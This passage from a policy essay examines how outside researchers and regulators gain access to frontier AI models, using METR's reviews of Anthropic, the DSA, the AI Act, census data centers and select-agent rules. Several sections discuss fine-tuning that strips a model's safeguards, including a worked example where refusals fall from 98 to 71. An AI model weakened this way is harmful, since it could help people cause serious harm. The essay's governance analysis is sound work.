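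The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

Before it got this deeper access, METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered a staff survey cited in the report weak evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and Anthropic's framing of it.

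The terms have improved too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto all of it. They saw only the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's November assessment drew on much more internal data, which gave METR a better basis for its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so readers were less able to check them.

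Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

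METR's published criticisms count against the idea that it simply protects Anthropic, but the point about authority is harder to answer. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But Anthropic could end METR's access after a bad report, which a bank can't do to a supervisor. Wagner's description of the 2020 election study as "independence by permission" fits METR's position well.

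An evaluator can depend on an AI company for access as well as money. Anthropic wants evaluators to have no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided access and free model use for its work. METR could lose that support by offending them, even if it takes no payment.

### Earlier proposals for deeper access

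Researchers were asking for better access before companies started embedding evaluators. In 2023, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* examined what access published safety research had needed and drew on interviews with researchers about what was holding them back. Needs varied widely, so the paper proposed "research APIs" that would give each approved project the minimum access needed to answer its question. The DSA's test of necessity and proportionality is similar.

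In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors who can only query a model may miss serious faults and misunderstand their causes. They called for "white-box" access, which would let auditors inspect a model's weights and internal activity and fine-tune it, and for information about how the company built and tested the model. To protect the weights, auditors could work in secure research environments similar to the research data centers. METR's November assessment provided much of the information about how the model was built and tested but did not involve training.

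A researcher who tests whether a model will produce forbidden content may break the company's terms of service, so the company could close her account or sue her. In their 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to do either to people who do such research in good faith, and suggested that independent bodies could help decide who qualifies. The idea comes largely from computer security, where many companies protect people who look for flaws in their software. The dispute between Facebook and researchers at New York University shows why platform researchers need the same protection.

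In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed standard reports for flaws in AI models and a center that would pass each report to every company the flaw affects. That would help a researcher who finds a way to train away one model's safeguards and suspects that the same method works on others. But a safe harbor protects only people who can already use a model. If a company stops selling fine-tuning, a promise not to punish anyone for misusing it does little to help researchers.

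### What could a researcher request from OpenAI?

OpenAI will have to start giving researchers data under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) in January 2027, the same month it stops accepting self-serve fine-tuning jobs. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which gives OpenAI four months to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

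ChatGPT qualified because about 159 million people a month use its search function in the EU. But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that most people mainly use it to chat, often without searching the web. The Commission calls this a "hybrid service". It designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging. OpenAI could similarly argue that the rules cover only answers based on a web search.

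Vermeulen and Lemoine think a company may still have to assess risks from the chat function, because the DSA's risk assessments must cover a service and its "related systems", and the chat function could count as one. They also argue that an assessment of the search function should include the model behind it, because the training data and the ranking of sources affect the quality of what users read.

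Suppose the psychologist in Vienna now wants to know whether ChatGPT encourages teenage girls to diet dangerously. OpenAI's European company is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator would decide on any application for non-public data.

| What she asks for | Route | Her chances |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers to thousands of test questions about dieting | Public data, Article 40(12) | Good for answers that use web search, if OpenAI has to allow automated questions |
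| Monthly numbers of teenagers who asked about dieting | Non-public data, Article 40(4) | Good, if OpenAI records users' ages and the request covers the chat function |
| The teenagers' conversations | Non-public data | Poor, unless she needs only a small sample with strong privacy protection |
| Results of OpenAI's own tests of safer answers | Non-public data | Good, because the delegated act lists A/B tests |
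| The model's weights | Non-public data, on a broad reading | Very poor |
| Permission to fine-tune the model | None | None under the present wording |

The first request would test whether access to data can include interacting with a model. The psychologist has a reasonable claim to send ChatGPT questions automatically and keep the answers. OpenAI might object that an answer, unlike a social media post, isn't data until somebody requests it. But a search engine also assembles its results pages on request, and a right to public search data would mean little if researchers couldn't collect those pages. The psychologist would still see only what an ordinary user sees, with all the safeguards in place.

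Fine-tuning goes much further because it creates a new model. A company can already object that it doesn't have the data a researcher wants. Meta has also argued that the law should not make it create new data, and creating a new model would be a much larger demand than creating a new log of users' clicks.

The psychologist could try asking for the weights instead. Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data", and the weights are a file of numbers that OpenAI already has. If the regulator ordered OpenAI to place a copy in a secure enclave with enough computing power, she could fine-tune it there. But she would first have to show that her study needed the weights. OpenAI would object, with a strong case on both points, that the weights are a trade secret and that their theft would endanger its service. The coordinators had approved no applications by mid-September, and they are unlikely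 to approve this one first.

She has a better chance of learning from training that OpenAI has already done. If the company compared two versions of its model on questions about eating disorders, she could ask for the results and the documents explaining the test. She could not choose the training examples or run a version that OpenAI had never tried.

The designation will also help researchers study other subjects. OpenAI is opening ChatGPT to advertisers across Europe and will have to publish a repository of the ads. Vermeulen and Lemoine also expect researchers to study how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects the visibility of news publishers.

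### The AI Act gives regulators access to models

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the DSA, does cover access to the model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the company's documents don't show whether the company complies with the law, or when the Commission is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

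| | Digital Services Act, Article 40 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Outside researchers | The Commission and experts it appoints |
| Who chooses the question | The researcher | The Commission |
| What they can see | Data | The model, including its source code |

An evaluation under the AI Act could perhaps include fine-tuning, since the Commission might need to know how easily training removes a model's safeguards. But experts working on it would be answering the Commission's question, and academics have no right to apply with questions of their own. Outside organisations can still influence the work. METR, for example, provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

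In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent evaluators assess the riskiest models before release, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. After release, they should also give some evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The companies also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's conditions, which is close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

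A version with few safeguards could replace some fine-tuning experiments, because a researcher could test what a model can do when it doesn't refuse without first training the refusals away. But she couldn't use it to repeat Betley and colleagues' experiment, which asked how training on one subject changes a model's behaviour on others. The company also sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, so the code gives no particular researcher a right to take part.

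No EU or US law gives an outside researcher the right to train a closed model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to give researchers access. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The companies choose whom they work with, and a researcher they turn away cannot enforce the pledge in court.

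## Where does the comparison between private data and dangerous models break down?

The census research data centers protect the people and firms in their data from exposure. An AI company that lets outsiders train its model also has to consider people who aren't in any of its files, because someone could use the trained model to harm them. Some differences change which rules would work, while others mainly change the cost of access.

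### Who could get hurt

If the restaurant economist uses payroll records from 3,000 firms, the Census Bureau knows that those are the firms she could expose and that it has to protect. The firms gave the Bureau their figures under a promise of confidentiality.

A vetting error rate that is acceptable for data could be far too high for a model, because a misused model could hurt anyone. Suppose vetting wrongly lets through one dishonest researcher in 1,000. The Bureau can estimate the worst case for the payroll records from the dataset's size and content. If a model gave the researcher real help with an attack, the worst case would depend on the attack, which she is unlikely to describe in her application.

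Neither the researcher nor the company can accept risk on behalf of the strangers a dangerous model might harm, so a public body should decide how much risk is tolerable. But this difference between private data and dangerous models matters only for some experiments. A historian who trains a model to read old handwriting, for example, is unlikely to put strangers in danger.

### What reviewers have to inspect

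Reviewers at a research data center can focus on the results that researchers take out, because the records stay on the server. After a training experiment, however, the most dangerous thing may be the model that stays on the company's machines. A table of scores could be harmless even if the model it came from gives harmful answers to anyone who can query it.

Researchers also remember what they learn. An economist could memorise a restaurant's payroll, and her oath forbids her from ever revealing it, but that figure concerns one firm and goes out of date. A training method could work on other models, and a researcher would still remember it even if output review stopped her from publishing it.

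### No budget for danger

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about one person, but nobody has a comparable formula for the danger from a trained model. That danger depends on who can use the model, what they already know, what else they would need and how well other people could defend themselves. It also doesn't add up predictably across experiments, since a researcher could run 100 harmless ones and discover a dangerous ability in the next.

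Some physical hazards do come in measurable amounts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins*, a US laboratory can hold small quantities of certain toxins without registering, and the limits vary widely by toxin. Such limits make sense for a substance that people use up. A model can answer any number of questions, so the number of copies would be a poor measure of the harm it could do.

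This difference is less of an obstacle than it seems, because the data centers also rely mostly on practical rules and judgement. But it does make refusals harder to challenge. An economist whose table falls below a minimum count can merge two categories and try again, while a researcher whose experiment is judged "too dangerous" has nothing to recalculate. The reviewer should therefore have to explain what harm they expect and what change would make the experiment acceptable.

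### Reading records and making models

The economist doesn't change the payroll records, and the Bureau can examine them before she arrives. A researcher who trains a model creates a new model that nobody has examined. Further training can weaken a model's safeguards, and it can have effects that nobody would predict from the training examples, as in Betley and colleagues' insecure-code experiment.

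Data research can also create new information. Linking two datasets may reveal facts that neither contains alone, so each link needs the Bureau's approval. But the Bureau can usually judge a link in advance from the records involved. A training experiment needs both advance approval and a test of the model after training, before more people can use it.

### What deletion can fix

Nobody can make a restaurant's payroll secret again once it is public, or recall a model's weights once someone has stolen and copied them. But a trained model that has never left the company is easier to deal with, because the company can switch it off or delete it.

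Deleting the model also destroys evidence. Another team that doubted the result could no longer test the same model, and the company might welcome the loss of a model that embarrassed it. The company could instead keep a sealed copy for a fixed period and let an outside body decide who may reopen it. Even if the model is deleted, the researcher still has her training examples and could use them on a model with published weights.

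### Secrets and chips

The payroll records contain other firms' secrets, whereas many of the secrets in a training experiment belong to the provider. A researcher who runs her own code on the provider's machines might learn how it built the model and later work for a competitor. A confidentiality agreement and limits on what she can inspect would reduce this risk. Neither should cover the behaviour she came to study, because the provider could then treat every fault as a trade secret.

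Computing cost is a more ordinary problem. Two economists can use the same payroll records without using them up, but two training runs need about twice as much computing time as one. A company could reasonably set a quota or charge for that time, and a funder could pay. But the company could not assume that experiments using little computing time are safe, because a small set of examples can be enough to change a model's behaviour.

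### How far the differences shrink

Much AI safety research uses harmless training data. Researchers might teach a model invented facts to see how it stores them, or train it to admit when it is unsure. Few people could do damage with the resulting models, so a long security review would delay the work for little benefit. But reviewers should judge the trained model as well as its training data.

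The weights also do not have to leave the company. If they stay there, a researcher cannot copy them, though she could still misuse the model while she has access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* suggests that future tools for structured access could make outside evaluation cheaper and more secure. It leaves open how much risk would justify giving evaluators deeper access.

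Finally, training can involve personal data. If a researcher trained a model on patients' messages, the model might repeat some of them to a later user. In that case, training access would need the research data centers' privacy rules, almost unchanged, as well as controls on dangerous models.

### Rules for dangerous pathogens

Microbiologists already work under access rules designed for dangerous materials. In 1995, however, no law prohibited anyone from acquiring plague bacteria, according to Morse (2015) in *Pathogen Security*. That year Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials, using a false letterhead to make his home look like a laboratory. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

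From 1997, US rules required laboratories to register if they sent or received certain dangerous biological agents. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax, and five people died. The FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held the bacterium, but the list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had not transferred any since 1997 did not have to register. Congress extended the rules to possession in 2002. A law that covered only the release of trained AI models would leave a similar gap, since the authorities might not know who had made a dangerous model.

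The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture now run the Federal Select Agent Program together. "Select agents" are the pathogens and toxins on its list, such as Ebola virus and ricin.

A laboratory's registration covers one site, named agents and specific activities, and lasts up to three years. The laboratory needs approval before it changes any of these. Research can still change under these rules. In its report on 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 551 approved changes to work objectives or their attached documents, an average of more than two for each of its 230 registered sites. The Census Bureau rarely lets a project expand, even though the danger it guards against is less deadly.

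Anyone who would have access to a select agent must also pass a security risk assessment. The FBI checks electronic records for disqualifying grounds listed in the law, such as a serious criminal conviction or unlawful drug use. In 2024 the program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and barred 18 people, seven of whom were in the country unlawfully. The check would catch few people who have bad intentions but a clean record.

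The rules are therefore stricter for the agents most suited to mass harm, known as Tier 1. The anthrax in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory, so the danger included people who already had access. An institution with Tier 1 agents must assess each person's suitability both before and after giving them access. It must also give staff a way to report worrying behaviour by colleagues. AI companies could use the same approach for the few experiments that might produce a very dangerous model, without imposing it on the historian.

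Inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program can arrive without notice and copy records. They carried out 196 inspections in 2024, and in 2025 the program took an average of 19 business days to issue a final report. If an AI company hosted training experiments, it would be the main site to inspect. That would reverse the usual relationship, in which the company checks the researcher and is not checked itself.

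Laboratories also keep an inventory of where each agent came from, where it is, who moved it and what became of it. In 2024 they reported nine losses and no thefts. One laboratory recovered its missing material, and the program attributed the other eight losses to poor record-keeping. An inventory works less well for computer files, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. A company would need logs of every copy, download and query as well as a list of models.

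Some experiments, such as deliberately making a pathogen resistant to a drug, can need separate approval. Without it, a laboratory may not do the experiment or keep what it produces. The program received only two such requests in 2024, both to make versions of botulinum toxin, and approved both.

The program reports that work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers since the program began in 2003 and has caused no known illness among the public. This record is encouraging, but it can't show how many thefts or attacks the rules prevented. Morse also acknowledges that people with some training can collect many of the agents from nature. Published model weights create the same problem for AI, because strict vetting for a closed model will prevent little harm if anyone can run the same experiment on a comparable public one.

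### What the rules cost researchers

The best evidence on the burden comes from a study by Dias and colleagues, which Morse summarises. They counted research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover, as a comparison.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper, compared with before |
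|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the unregulated bacterium also became more expensive. If its costs show what would have happened without the rules, the extra increase was about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even those figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse notes that the study did not account for changes in the type of research or for the cost of animal experiments in high-security laboratories. He works at the CDC and helped design the original rules, so he has some reason to defend them, but his objection is sound.

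After 2002, funding for the field rose sharply, scientists published more papers, and more institutions took part. New researchers entered, although many did not stay. International collaboration declined in anthrax research but not in Ebola research.

Survey results are also mixed. In 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers who worked with select agents said they had spent research money on required security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. In a later survey, 93% agreed that these agents should be regulated, and respondents considered the security risk assessment the most effective part of the rules. But many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

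Registration can take years. Of the 15 applications for new registration that the program handled in 2024, 12 came from earlier years, including two from 2019. The program approved one of the 2019 applications, and the applicant withdrew the other. The number of registered sites has fallen from more than 400 at the end of 2012 to 230 at the end of 2024. The rules may have driven some laboratories out, but the figures don't separate that effect from changes in funding, research interests or the list of regulated agents. All three laboratories that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents.

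With waits this long, researchers couldn't study AI models while they were still current. The scientists' support for regulation is encouraging, though they would probably have objected more if the rules had also required every microbiologist to register to study harmless organisms such as yeast.

### Lists and outcomes

A list makes clear to researchers which materials are covered, but it can miss new dangers. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* criticises the Select Agent Program for covering only whole genomes and not other genetic sequences of concern. A list of restricted AI models would go out of date even faster, and it wouldn't account for what a researcher planned to do with the models.

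The US government has recently moved towards judging research by its likely results. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) names seven dangerous outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. It bars federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving such an outcome, if the consequences for society could be serious. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the policy replaces earlier oversight policies built around a limited list of pathogens. The select agent rules, which are based on legislation, remain in force.

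If an experiment might produce one of the seven outcomes, an independent body reviews it before an agency can fund it. The body should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Scientists classify their own proposals first, but the body may audit up to a quarter of those they declare free of such risk. A scientist whose work unexpectedly may meet the definition of prohibited research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report it can mean up to five years without federal life sciences funding.

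The policy mostly exempts purely computational research, even when it uses software to design new biological agents, so it would rarely apply to a training experiment. The government plans to form a group to monitor advances where biology and AI meet.

An outcome rule can cover a danger that nobody listed, but it can also cover too much. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the microbiologists' society ASM objected that the policy on this research defines its categories broadly and that closing down such research will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Similarly, a law that restricted every AI experiment that might weaken a model's safeguards would restrict almost all fine-tuning. The law should apply only where the weakened model could help people do serious harm that they could not easily do with models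 already available.

### One experiment, two reviews

Suppose a computer scientist wants to know whether a closed model stays safe after a clinic trains it to answer patients. She has 5,000 real messages about appointments and prescriptions. She plans to train the model on them, then ask it 100 questions it should refuse to answer and publish how many it refuses. The model's developer would run the training and keep the weights.

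A privacy reviewer would first ask the scientist to remove names and birth dates from the messages and leave out patients with rare conditions, whom a neighbour might recognise. After training, someone would check whether the model repeated any message. She could publish the number of refusals because it contains nothing about a patient. If the model revealed no personal information, the reviewer would not object to sharing it with other researchers.

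A hazard reviewer would find little to worry about in the messages and would ask what the model could do if it stopped refusing. If it were no more capable than models anyone can download, the reviewer could approve the study quickly. If it were the company's most capable model, the reviewer would allow the experiment on the company's machines but limit who could query the trained model. The scientist would record only whether the model refused, not the text of any harmful answer. She would also agree to stop if it refused fewer than 90 of the 100 questions.

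Suppose the original model refuses 98 questions and the trained one refuses 71. The privacy reviewer's decision stays the same, because the patients are no more exposed than before, but the hazard reviewer would now put the model in a different category. Under the select agent rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, the government can exempt a weakened strain of a pathogen, but the exemption ends if someone restores the strain's ability to cause disease. Similarly, the company's safeguards made the original model safe enough to sell, and the training has partly undone them.

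| Decision | Privacy review | Hazard review |
|---|---|---|
| Use the 5,000 messages | Only after removing identifying details | Yes |
| Train the company's most capable model | Yes | Yes, with a limit on who can use the result |
| Continue after refusals fall to 71 | Yes | Pause, report and test the model |
| Publish the number of refusals | Yes | Probably, after telling the company |
| Share the trained model | Yes, if it reveals nothing about patients | No |
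| Repeat the study on a stronger model | Yes, if the data and safeguards are the same | Only after a further check |

The pause needs care, because the fall in refusals is what the scientist set out to detect. If the hazard reviewer ended the project there, the scientist could not find out why refusals fell, and the clinic might train a model with the same fault. The company can freeze a hosted model without destroying it, so the reviewer could test it, tighten access if necessary and let the scientist continue. This works only if the reviewer acts quickly and does not answer to the company, which might prefer the result to stay unexplained.

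Small changes to the study would shift the work from one review to the other. If the scientist made up the messages, the privacy reviewer would have almost nothing to do and could approve the release of a model with weaker safeguards. If she used real messages to train a small public model, the hazard reviewer could approve the study in a day, but the privacy reviewer would still have to protect every patient.
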